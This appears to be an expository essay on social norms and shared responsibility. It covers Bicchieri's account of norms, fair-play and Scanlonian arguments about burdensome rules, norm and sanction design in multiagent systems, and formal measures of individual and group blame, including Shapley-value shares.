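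A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. Suppose everyone at a bus stop would happily queue if the others did, but after a week of cancelled buses, each person expects the others to push. On Bicchieri's definition, the norm of queueing still exists, although nobody now prefers to follow it.

Conditional preferences also change the problem that people face. Suppose two neighbours share a stairwell, and each can sweep it or leave it to the other. Bicchieri's rankings for a narrowly self-interested person and for a norm follower would look like this:

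| Rank | Self-interested neighbour | Norm follower |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Only the other sweeps | Both sweep |
| Second | Both sweep | Neither sweeps |
| Third | Neither sweeps | Only the other sweeps |
| Worst | Only she sweeps | Only she sweeps |

A self-interested neighbour does better by not sweeping, whatever the other does. A norm follower wants to do what the other does. Two norm followers will therefore keep the stairwell clean if each trusts the other to sweep, and leave it dirty otherwise.

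Bicchieri does not specify how many conditional followers are enough for a norm to exist. A norm in a small group may need nearly everyone to be a conditional follower, while a new norm, or one that people consider unimportant, may exist with far fewer. People also differ in how many others must conform before they will, and they can only estimate how many do. A false rumour that everyone is cheating could therefore end compliance without changing anyone's preferences.

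Some people keep the same rule unconditionally. In *Diagnosing Norms*, a later chapter, Bicchieri observes that fairness may be a social norm for one person and a moral norm for another, who would act fairly even if she saw unfairness all the time. A population that keeps a rule usually includes both kinds of people, who will react differently if compliance starts to fall.

### Norms that nobody wants

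People can prefer to conform to a norm they dislike. Bicchieri uses "prefer" for what someone would choose all things considered, so a person who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. A mother who hates hitting her child may still prefer to do it because other parents nearby hit theirs and would look down on her if she didn't.

If everyone is in this mother's position, a norm that nobody supports can persist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Bicchieri explains some of these norms by *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people behave alike in public while each wrongly believes she is the only one with private doubts. In her example, most women in a community dislike wearing a veil, but each takes the others' veils as a sign of religious conviction. Each concludes that the others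 expect her to wear one, and when she does, she gives them the same misleading evidence.

Bicchieri also cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them were willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. In "Misperceived Social Norms" (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Correcting this belief made the men more willing to help their wives look for jobs.

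People may even enforce a norm that they privately reject. In laboratory experiments by Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy (2009), people who had gone along with a group's opinion about some wines under social pressure publicly criticised the one person who disagreed. Criticising a dissenter makes the critic's own agreement look sincere and makes the norm look more popular than it is.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rule that everyone secretly rejects, such as a rule that women must wear a veil, is a norm at all. For Bicchieri it can be, because her definition requires only beliefs about what others do and expect. Brennan and his co-authors require a significant proportion of the group to actually have the corresponding attitudes, so on their account people only think that there is a norm. Bicchieri's definition is better for predicting behaviour, since the pressure on each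 woman is real and she may be punished for going without a veil. Brennan's definition is a better guide to whether she would then owe anyone an explanation. It suggests that she wouldn't, and so does Valentini's account, which bases the moral force of norms on people's authentic commitments. Nobody has any such commitment here, so nobody has a sincere complaint against her.

### One person's threshold

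In "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on a small difference between two groups' preferences. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must do something before she will join in. In his example, a hundred people in a square have thresholds for breaking windows of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and those two are enough to bring in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all hundred are rioting.

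Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, and everyone else is the same. The first person breaks a window as before, but the two people with threshold 2 see only one rioter, so neither of them joins and nobody else does either. This change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51 and reduces the number of rioters from 100 to 1.

Someone who saw only the results would probably think that the first crowd was violent and the second law-abiding, although the two crowds want almost exactly the same things. Similarly, the collapse of a norm may not mean that most people had stopped caring about it. In the first crowd, 99 people would have left the windows alone if nobody had started.

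The first person does the same thing in both crowds, and she could have avoided it in both. In the first crowd, however, she also starts a riot, because nobody would have joined in if she had done nothing, so she is causally responsible for more. But other people could also have limited the riot. If the person with threshold 1 had refused, there would have been only one rioter, and if the person with threshold 50 had refused, only fifty.

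Whether she is more *blameworthy* in the first crowd depends on what she could tell about it. Suppose she can't distinguish the crowds and thinks each is equally likely. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, which uses probabilities from before the action, breaking the window raises the chance of a riot by 0.5 whichever crowd she is in. She is then equally blameworthy with respect to a riot in both crowds, and the difference in outcome is luck. She would be more blameworthy in the first crowd if she knew the others were about to follow her. How to divide the blame among all hundred people is a separate question.

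"Everyone else was doing it" can be a good excuse for breaking a norm that works only if most people keep it. Once 79 passengers have pushed onto a bus, for example, there is no queue left for the eightieth to spoil. But the excuse fails for rioters with a high threshold, who break windows only after many others have, because the owner of the eightieth window loses as much as the owner of the first.

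### When a norm burdens some people more than others

Suppose the residents of a block of flats adopt a rule against running washing machines after eight in the evening. The rule is a minor nuisance for most of them, but one resident, a nurse, gets home from work at nine, so she would have to do all her washing on her days off. Nobody asked her before adopting the rule. On Bicchieri's definition, it can be a social norm in the building whatever the nurse thinks, because enough other residents are conditional followers. But she may still doubt that she owes it to her neighbours to keep the rule.

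One argument that she does comes from Hart's 1955 essay "Are There Any Natural Rights?", which John Rawls later developed into the duty of *fair play*. People who restrict their freedom under shared rules are entitled to similar restraint from those who have benefited. The nurse enjoys the quiet on her evenings at home, so if she runs her machine at half past nine, she takes advantage of her neighbours' restraint without returning it. Disliking the rule isn't enough to exempt her, since most people would like to be the one exception to a useful rule.

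Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can't create an obligation just by giving someone a benefit. He imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining everyone over it. One man has enjoyed listening from his window. Nozick thinks the man has no duty to give up a day when his turn comes, particularly since he might have preferred neither the entertainment nor the work.

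Rawls limited the duty to people who accept the benefits of a just scheme. A. John Simmons (1979) argued that this leaves out most citizens, because they merely receive benefits such as public safety and have no real chance to decline them. George Klosko replied that people can have the duty without accepting the benefit, as long as practically everyone needs it, it is worth the burden on them, and the scheme shares its burdens fairly. Evening quiet is less essential than public safety, so Klosko's reply doesn't clearly cover the nurse.

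The fair-play argument is most convincing when each person gains more than she gives up. An average gain across the residents isn't enough. If the nurse sleeps during the day and works most evenings, she gets little of the quiet and bears most of the burden, so her neighbours can't fairly accuse her of taking advantage of them.

Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a test that doesn't depend on whether someone has benefited. Roughly, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, assuming that everyone wants principles that others could accept. One applies the test by comparing individual people's objections. The nurse objects that the rule uses up her days off. Her neighbours could object that an exception for her would mean an hour of faint rumbling on some evenings. The nurse's objection seems stronger, so she can reasonably reject a rule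 without an exception. The result might differ if her bedroom-side neighbour were seriously ill and needed to sleep early.

Wanting something more strongly doesn't automatically give someone a stronger objection. In "Preference and Urgency" (1975), Scanlon imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but others have less reason to help him build it than to help him eat. Likewise, a resident who badly wants to play the drums at midnight may have a weaker claim than the nurse, who would merely like to do her washing.

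People can reasonably object to something because of the effects of generally allowing it. Bicchieri describes someone at the back of a queue who pays the person at the front to swap places. Nobody else waits longer, but many people still dislike the exchange, because if it became common the rich would never have to wait and the poor always would. Most also feel they have no right to complain about a single swap. Under Scanlon's test, however, we consider what would happen if people were generally free to do this.

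Scanlon also explains how a norm can bind someone who would have chosen a different one. If a situation needs some rule and several rules would pass his test, people should follow the one their community generally accepts, even if not unanimously, and not break it just because it is inconvenient. A resident who would have preferred quiet hours to start at half past eight should still be quiet from eight.

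Some critics argue that comparing individuals' objections one at a time ignores how many people have them. In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones, a technician, is trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching. This is plausible for Jones, but less so if sparing one person would make a great many others each suffer almost as badly. A norm for allocating medical treatment, for example, would be hard to justify if it did not take into account how many patients it would help.

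Another objection is that the test is redundant. If the rule is unfair because it ruins the nurse's days off, it seems unnecessary to add that she could reasonably reject it. Scanlon can answer that her hardship doesn't show the rule is unfair until we compare it with the hardship that other rules would cause. The test therefore adds a comparison, but that comparison depends on judgements about which burdens are serious, and people with different values will make those judgements differently.

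The nurse can also reasonably complain about the procedure, since nobody asked her, but that doesn't by itself allow her to ignore the rule. If her neighbours had chosen a rule that she couldn't reasonably reject, they would owe her an apology and a chance to comment, but she would still have to keep it. In practice, though, people who don't ask are more likely to choose a rule that someone can reasonably reject. If the nurse runs her machine at half past nine, she has broken a norm and should be willing to explain why, but her neighbours have little reason to blame her.

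### Choosing norms for people with different values

Software designers often have to choose norms before anyone has had a chance to object. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) proposes a research programme for choosing norms in systems that combine people, organisations and software agents. Everyone with an interest in such a system is a *stakeholder*, but only some, called *principals*, make decisions in it. When a hospital transfers patients, for example, nurses and doctors are principals, but the patients usually are not.

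Designers would first find out the stakeholders' goals and how they rank values such as safety and privacy. A person's ranking may vary with the situation. Charlie, who is visually impaired, prefers safety to privacy when he travels, so his software agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. The agent doesn't need to do this when he travels with a friend he trusts.

Murukannaiah and colleagues doubt that surveys will reveal these preferences, because people's answers about hypothetical dilemmas don't predict what they do in real ones. They want software to learn instead from what people do, what they approve of and what others sanction. But unpopular norms make this unreliable too. A program that observed the women in Bicchieri's example would probably conclude that they valued the veil.

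The designers would then choose norms according to an *ethical posture*. Murukannaiah and colleagues give two examples. A utilitarian posture maximises total welfare, and an egalitarian posture minimises differences in how well the system satisfies people's preferences. Suppose a library has 90 users who want silence and 10 carers who must be reachable in an emergency. Each user scores three possible rules from 0 to 10:

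| Rule | Each of 90 readers | Each of 10 carers | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones off | 10 | 0 | 900 | 10 |
| Phones on silent, calls in the corridor | 8 | 7 | 790 | 1 |
| Calls allowed at desks | 3 | 3 | 300 | 0 |

The utilitarian posture selects the first rule because its average score of 9.0 is the highest, but the average doesn't show that the carers can hardly use the library under this rule. The egalitarian posture, taken literally, selects the third rule because it has no gap, although everybody prefers the second to the third. A better way to choose might be to give priority to whoever is worst off, which would select the second rule.

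The scores may also be misleading. A scale from 0 to 10 doesn't show that missing an emergency call is much worse for a carer than hearing a phone vibrate is for a reader. If "phones off" counted as −20 for each carer, its total would be 700 and even the utilitarian posture would select the second rule. But if people can choose any number, they have a reason to exaggerate.

Designers could use only rankings instead of numbers, but people's rankings may not combine into a ranking for the group. Suppose one person ranks safety above privacy above convenience, another ranks privacy above convenience above safety, and a third ranks convenience above safety above privacy. Two of the three prefer safety to privacy, two prefer privacy to convenience, and two prefer convenience to safety. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

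Murukannaiah and colleagues also suggest that stakeholders negotiate. Each offer would be a full proposal for the system, and stakeholders would accept, reject or counter it depending on how well it served their values. The carers could then hold out for the second rule. But stakeholders who badly need an agreement can't easily refuse one, and patients who have no part in the negotiation can't refuse at all. The proposal is also meant for people with conflicting requirements but similar values, so it doesn't resolve the harder disagreements between people whose values differ.

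If the library adopts "phones off" and a carer answers a call from a hospital, the total of 900 is a poor reason to blame her. She could reasonably have rejected that rule, because the second rule would have burdened the readers only slightly.

### Fitting sanctions to preferences

Even if nobody can reasonably reject a norm, some people will want to break it more than others, so a penalty that deters one person may not deter another. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes a way to adjust penalties while a system is running. It uses a simulation of driverless cars on a two-lane ring road with a speed limit. Each car has a budget, which is the most it will pay to drive at a given speed, and preferences about its speed. From the spread of budgets, the system can calculate the largest proportion of cars that would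 have a reason to speed at each level of penalty.

The city council in the simulation wants short journeys and few stationary cars. The system therefore records how often cars obey the limit and how well the traffic meets these aims, in light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, to estimate how obedience affects the council's aims in each situation. If the results are poor, it revises the penalty by one of two strategies:

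- *synergy* works out whether more or less speeding would help, and tries the nearest new penalty that should have that effect;
- *sensitivity* also estimates how much the amount of speeding needs to change.

Each of four situations could have one of four penalties, making 256 combinations. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested strategies starting from every combination, with three mixes of cars and two speed limits. Their strategies took an average of 9.85 steps to find a satisfactory combination, compared with 92.39 for three strategies that ignored the data. This comparison slightly exaggerates the advantage, because one of those three was extremely slow and the best averaged only 31. Sensitivity still did much better, averaging 5. Synergy averaged 15, but in two of the six tests it was slower than the best strategy that ignored the data.

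More obedience wasn't always better. In the test with mostly cautious cars and the lower speed limit, only 10 of the 256 combinations were satisfactory, and all of them involved some speeding. The council would be charging drivers for violations that helped the traffic. This suggests that the limit itself needed changing, which the method doesn't do. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues use data from the running system to revise norms in a later paper, *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*.

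A simpler example shows why the distribution of preferences matters to a penalty. Suppose 60 agents each gain 2 by violating a norm, 30 gain 5 and 10 gain 20. The *expected sanction* is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a penalty of 60 with a 10% chance gives 6. If agents violate the norm whenever they gain more than this, the results are as follows:

| Expected sanction | Agents deterred | Agents who still violate |
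|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 30 who gain 5 and 10 who gain 20 |
| 6 | 90 | 10 who gain 20 |
| 21 | 100 | None |

The average gain is 4.7. If all hundred agents gained exactly that amount, an expected sanction of 4.8 would deter all of them. In the mixed population, it deters only 60 agents, the same 60 that a sanction of 3 deters.

These calculations assume that penalties don't change what people want. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be considerate to the staff, and the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy.

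### Does deterrence show what anyone deserves?

Deterring the last 10 agents takes a sanction of more than 20, but this doesn't show that they deserve one. Some might be rushing a passenger to hospital, while others might enjoy frightening pedestrians. They count the same in the calculation because they gain the same amount. A sanction of 21 would deter the drivers with a good reason along with the rest.

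A person's willingness to pay also depends on wealth. In Dell'Anna and colleagues' simulation, three types of car, BraveRich, BraveMiddleClass and BravePoor, share a preference for driving fast but have different budgets. If a fine stops only the poorer drivers, that doesn't mean the richer ones care less about safety. Finland sets many fines in proportion to income, partly so that the same offence is a similar burden for rich and poor. Fining one of two equally rich drivers more just because she enjoys speeding more would be much harder to justify.

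A driver who is harder to deter sometimes deserves a larger penalty because she shows less regard for others. But the size of her gain from violating the norm can't establish this, because it doesn't show why she wanted to violate it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest using degrees of sanctionability to set penalties for individuals. A single number could then confuse the penalty someone deserves with the penalty needed to deter her.

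The fine needed to deter speeding can rise without drivers becoming any more blameworthy. If a city removes half its speed cameras and drivers are half as likely to get caught, it must double the fine to keep the same expected sanction. Hart argued in a 1959 lecture that a system of punishment can have deterrence as its general aim while fairness limits whom it punishes and how severely. On this view, the city may consider how drivers' preferences are distributed when it decides which fines would work, but it shouldn't impose a fine out of proportion to the offence, even if nothing smaller would deter the last 10 drivers.

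## What does each member answer for when a group breaks a norm?

A traveller is about to cross a desert when an enemy poisons the water in his canteen. A second enemy, unaware of the poison, later empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) traces the case to McLaughlin, a legal scholar.

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened *but for* what a person did. If the poisoner had done nothing, the traveller would still have died of thirst. If the other enemy had left the canteen alone, the traveller would have died from drinking the poison. Under this test, neither enemy caused the death, although the traveller would have lived if neither had touched his water.

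Each enemy still answers for attempted murder, which he could have avoided by himself. Norms about outcomes are harder to deal with when several people cause the outcome together. If a village takes more fish from a lake than the law allows and is fined, somebody must decide how much of the fine each villager owes.

### Counting the changes that would have mattered

In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repair the but-for test by also allowing other facts to change. In one of their examples, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Each match counts as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the other arsonist had done nothing. Further conditions restrict which facts one may change, so that an act doesn't count as a cause if it played no part in how the outcome actually came about.

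Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a measure. If an act was a cause, let $k$ be the smallest number of other facts one must change before the outcome depends on that act alone. The *degree of responsibility* is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is 0 if the act was not a cause. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1. Each arsonist has a degree of 1/2 if either match was enough, and of 1 if the fire needed both.

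The degrees add up to 6 for the six supporters in the close election and to 11/6 for the eleven in the landslide, so they are not shares of a single whole.

In the canteen case, the answer depends on how much detail the model contains. If it records only what each enemy did and whether the traveller died, both enemies have a degree of 1/2. If it also records whether he died of thirst or poison, the poisoner's degree drops to 0, because the poison never reached anyone.

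The other enemy's degree of responsibility is then either 1 or 1/2. It is 1 if we may imagine that he left the canteen alone and the poison still didn't kill the traveller, as in fact it didn't. If we rule this out as unreasonable, because the traveller would have drunk poisoned water and survived, we must also imagine that the poisoner did nothing, and the degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) likewise gives Billy a degree of 0 and makes Suzy's depend on which imagined situations are allowed.

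The order of events matters too. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) considers a version in which the traveller may have drunk before the canteen was empty. If he did, the poisoner caused his death, not the enemy who emptied the canteen. *Probabilistic cause and the thirsty traveler* (2002) instead analyses causes by how acts change the chance of an outcome, but it too counts only the removal of the water as a cause in the standard version.

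A degree of responsibility of 0 may seem too low for someone who poisoned a man's water. Chockler and Halpern therefore distinguish responsibility from *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what he believed before he acted. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues point out in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2019) that the poisoner's degree of blame can be 1 if he was certain that his poison would kill the traveller. The other enemy's can also be 1. Both results seem right, but they don't determine how a court should divide a bill between the two men.

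### When no member seems to be responsible

Some philosophers think that a group can break a norm without any member being responsible. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, illustrate this kind of responsibility void with a hiring committee. Its three members vote on whether a candidate meets each of three criteria, and the committee invites her if each criterion gets a majority of yes votes.

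| Criterion | A's opinion | B's opinion | C's opinion | Majority opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
| Teaching | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Administration | Met | Met | Not met | Met |

The committee invites her, although all three members think she is unqualified. If they are right, it is hard to say who is at fault. Philip Pettit discussed a similar case in 2007 and concluded that the group is responsible but none of its members is.

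Braham and van Hees replied in 2011 that each member could have done more to avoid the invitation by voting "no" on every criterion. On their account, this makes all three responsible if voting against their real opinions is eligible, meaning that others could reasonably ask it of them. Braham and van Hees think it often is, because people commonly vote strategically.

Much depends on that proviso. The committee asked for honest opinions, and A would have had to call a good teacher a bad one. It seems unfair to blame A for answering truthfully. But once the votes were known, A could also have said that nobody in the room wanted to invite this candidate. If members have a duty to speak up in such a case, all three neglected it, so there is no responsibility void.

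Duijf and Van De Putte show that voids remain logically possible even if members may vote untruthfully, but they also prove that a large class of procedures never produces them. The main requirement is that the rule be *monotonic*, which roughly means that meeting a given criterion always counts in the same direction. The hiring committee's rule is monotonic, but a rule that gave a grant only to people who are good at exactly one of research and teaching would not be. Under that rule, voting "no" on someone's research could help her get the grant, so members may have no obvious way to vote safely against giving it to her.

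In later work, Braham and van Hees find that a procedure in which no single person dictates the result can avoid voids only by allowing *fragmented* responsibility, in which different members are responsible for different features of what the group did. For example, one committee member might answer for hiring a poor teacher and another for exceeding the budget, while nobody answers for the combination.

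Voids may be more likely when people are trying to cooperate. While competitors each ask what they should do given what others might do, members of a team can ask what the *team* should do and then do their part, which philosophers call team reasoning. This can go wrong even if everybody reasons well. For example, if the red and blue cars must not block the intersection and it doesn't matter which of them waits, drivers who can't communicate may both sensibly wait, and the intersection stays blocked. They could have kept the norm together, but neither seems to have made a mistake.

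If the cars, or the people who designed them, could have settled earlier on a rule such as giving way to the right, then someone is answerable for not doing so. If they had no way to settle on one, they could have cleared the intersection only by luck, and it is misleading to say that the pair could have kept the norm. Many apparent responsibility voids arise from counting a joint plan as available to the group without considering what any member could have done to bring it about. Braham and van Hees had already argued in their 2009 draft that philosophers infer such voids too quickly.

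This approach doesn't work in some cases. The philosopher Gunnar Björnsson argues that people can be jointly responsible for an outcome that none of them controls, even if they don't know that the others exist. For example, three farmers might each let chemicals run into a lake, where any two loads are enough to kill the fish. No farmer could have saved the fish alone, and none of them knew there was anyone to coordinate with. Each is still responsible for breaking the rule against polluting the lake. But they seem to be responsible for the deaths of the fish together, rather than as separate culprits.

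### What a group could have prevented, and at what cost

Friedenberg and Halpern account for the difficulty of coordinating when they calculate blame. In their example, a hundred fishermen each overfish, correctly expecting that enough others will do the same to wipe out the fish. Under the cost formula for single agents, each is almost blameless, because holding back would hardly have changed the outcome. But the fishermen could have saved the fish as a group.

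Their solution is to assess groups first. Let $G$ be a group, and consider anything that its members could feasibly have brought about by coordinating. Let $\delta$ be how much this would have lowered the probability of the violation, and $c$ how much more it would have cost the members of $G$ in total than what they did. As before, $N$ sets how much cost matters. The group's blameworthiness is

$$b(G)=\max\left[\delta\times\frac{N-\max(c,0)}{N}\right]$$

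where the outer maximum is taken over everything that $G$ could have brought about. The cost includes the trouble of coordinating. If no two fishermen speak the same language, this cost is enormous and $b(G)$ is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished, $b(G)$ is high.

Friedenberg and Halpern attach a cost directly to each pattern of behaviour that coordination could have produced, rather than modelling the meetings or the lobbying. This lets them count side effects, such as the pollution from one fisherman's boat if he takes the others out on the lake to awaken their sense of responsibility. They also require that a group be at least as blameworthy as any smaller group within it, since the larger group could always have left the work to the smaller one.

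### Dividing the blame among three flatmates

Three flatmates, A, B and C, have left a heavy wardrobe in front of a fire exit, which their building's rules require them to keep clear. Any two of them could move it in a minute, but none of them can move it alone, and they all leave it there. If the effort is negligible, each flatmate individually has a blameworthiness of 0, while any pair, or all three together, has a blameworthiness of 1.

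Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blameworthiness using the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. If the members join the group one at a time, how much each adds to its blameworthiness can depend on the order in which they join. A member's share is the average of what that member adds over all possible orders. In the wardrobe example, whoever joins second adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each flatmate comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

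For a group of $n$ members, the share of member $i$ is

$$s_i=\sum_{G\ni i}\frac{(|G|-1)!\,(n-|G|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[b(G)-b(G\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

The sum covers every group $G$ that includes $i$, and $|G|$ is the number of its members. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which $i$ joins immediately after the other members of $G$.

Friedenberg and Halpern defend this choice with three axioms:

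- *efficiency*: the shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group;
- *symmetry*: giving the members different names doesn't change anyone's share;
- *strong monotonicity*: if a member adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, the member's share is at least as large in that situation.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all three.

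Efficiency is the easiest of these to doubt. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a 1968 argument by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew. The taste comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient contributes a definite amount of it. So Cooper would presumably deny that individual shares must add up to the total.

The example of the two arsonists raises a different doubt about the Shapley value. Either man could have saved the forest by himself if the fire needed both matches, but not if one match was enough. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each man a responsibility of 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, while the Shapley value gives each man 1/2 in both. It seems wrong that someone who could have prevented the whole fire should be only half to blame because another person could have prevented it too.

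The law often avoids this result. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers, who must then try to get some of the money back from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think that shares of blame become relevant at this later stage. They also cite Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, who in 2016 applied the Shapley value to lawsuits in which the damage each person did depended on what earlier people had done, and found that it fitted some past rulings. Shares that add up to the total are suited to dividing damages, but less obviously to judging how badly each person behaved.

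### The reluctant flatmate

Now suppose that A hates helping. With $N=10$, moving the wardrobe has a cost of 6 for A and close to 0 for B and C. The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} could still have cleared the exit, but each pair's blameworthiness falls to $(10-6)/10=0.4$. The blameworthiness of {B, C} and of the whole group remains 1, because B and C could have moved the wardrobe without A.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
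|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

A's share drops from 0.33 to 0.13, and B's and C's shares each rise to 0.43. If the building's owner fined the flat £300 and split the fine in these proportions, A would pay £40 and the others £130 each.

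Friedenberg and Halpern accept this kind of result. In their main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and one member votes no. She thinks each of the other six has a 60% chance of voting yes, and that all seven could raise this to 95% by applying social pressure. The group's blameworthiness for the bill's failure is 0.39. Changing her vote would cost her an extra 2,000, and her share is 0.073. A colleague with the same beliefs, for whom changing her vote would cost only 500, has a share of 0.120. Friedenberg and Halpern say this is to be expected, since it was easier for the colleague to vote yes.

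The defence works well if A has a bad back. B and C could have moved the wardrobe easily, while A would have been in pain for days, so most people would think that moving it was mainly up to B and C.

It works badly if A is just lazy. All three knew about the wardrobe and left it where it was, but A's share of the responsibility is the smallest because A cares least about helping. B and C acted no differently than before, and their shares rise only because efficiency requires the shares to add up to the same total when A's falls. The same thing happens in the committee, where the shares must add up to 0.39. Each of the other six has a share of about 0.053 using the reluctant member's figures, compared with 0.045 using her colleague's.

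Members get even less blame when the whole group is lazy. If each flatmate counted helping as a cost of 3, the total cost for any pair would be 6, and the group's blameworthiness would fall to 0.4. Each flatmate's share would be 0.13, even though the exit would be just as blocked and just as easy to clear.

As with a single agent, one could use reasonable costs instead of A's own. A bad back would then lower A's share but laziness would not, so a lazy A's share would return to 1/3. This solves the worst of the problem, but it doesn't explain why A's bad back should make B and C *more* blameworthy than they would have been with a healthy flatmate. B and C could have moved the wardrobe together in either case, so their failure was the same.

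If the aim is to judge each person morally, one could reduce A's share to 0.13 and leave B and C at 0.33. The shares would add up to only 0.8, but moral blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed sum. If the aim is to pay a £300 fine, these shares would leave £60 that someone still has to pay. It may well be fair to ask B and C for it as a way of sharing the cost, but not because they behaved any worse.

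Other results from the committee are more convincing. A member who votes yes, but otherwise has the same beliefs and costs as the reluctant member, has a share of only 0.022. Her share is above 0 because she could have put pressure on the others, so the measure includes something like a duty to coordinate. If the reluctant member thinks that social pressure is less effective, the group's blameworthiness falls to 0.317, but her own share rises slightly, to 0.079, because her vote matters more when persuading others is unlikely to work.

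### Shares based on ability alone

Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues leave preferences out altogether. On their definition, a group is responsible for a bad state of affairs if it meets two conditions:

- at some earlier moment, its members had a joint strategy that would have prevented the state of affairs whatever anyone else did;
- no smaller group within it had such a strategy.

The strategy must not rely on anything the members don't know. The method then assigns 1 to every group that includes a responsible group and 0 to the rest, and uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility.

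In the canteen case, neither enemy alone could have ensured that the traveller survived, but together they could have, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Dastani and Yazdanpanah call this approach agent-oriented because it starts from what agents can do. They call Chockler and Halpern's approach event-oriented because it starts from what caused what.

In a more elaborate example, four leaders visit a king. North and East have pills with 1 and 3 grams of poison, and West and South have pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. One gram of either cancels one gram of the other, but 4 grams of either left over will kill. North and East can reach the king's wine first, and West and South afterwards. All four drop in their pills, leaving 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

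South could have prevented this with the help of any one of the others. Without South, the other three would all have had to act together, with East adding his poison and North and West holding back. South therefore gets a share of 1/2 and the other three get 1/6 each. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe this as more responsibility for those with more power. Power here isn't measured by how much poison someone carries, since North, with one gram, gets the same share as East, with three.

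This method assigns each flatmate 1/3 of the responsibility, however much A hates lifting. A bad back is no excuse either, unless it makes lifting impossible. The shares can also fail to reflect what people actually did, for example when C starts pushing the wardrobe at the same moment as A and B decide to do nothing.

| Situation | Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | Shares by cost (Friedenberg and Halpern) | Shares by ability (Yazdanpanah and colleagues) |
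|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps, equal costs | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Nobody helps, A is averse | 1/2 each | A 0.13, B and C 0.43 | 1/3 each |
| Only C pushes | A and B 1, C 0 | A and B 1/2, C 0 | 1/3 each |

In the last row, C did everything one could ask, assuming C couldn't persuade the others. The ability method still assigns C a third of the responsibility, because C belonged to two pairs that could have cleared the exit. If A and B could have joined in after C started, C's share falls to 0, because at that point either of them could have solved the problem alone. It seems odd that C's responsibility should depend on whether the others could join later, since C did the same thing either way.

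Before a norm is broken, ability is a good basis for deciding who should handle a task. Afterwards, one also needs to know who did their part and how much of a burden it would reasonably have been for the others to do theirs.

### Computing shares in large groups

Three flatmates can form eight groups, counting the empty one. Twenty people can form just over a million, and a hundred fishermen about $10^{30}$, too many for any computer to assess one by one. *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) concludes that such divisions of responsibility have desirable fairness properties but don't scale. It calls the canteen case a responsibility void, but only in the weaker sense that it is unclear how much each enemy is responsible for.

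Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues prove that checking whether even one group is responsible belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. Chockler and Halpern prove a similar result for their degrees of responsibility.

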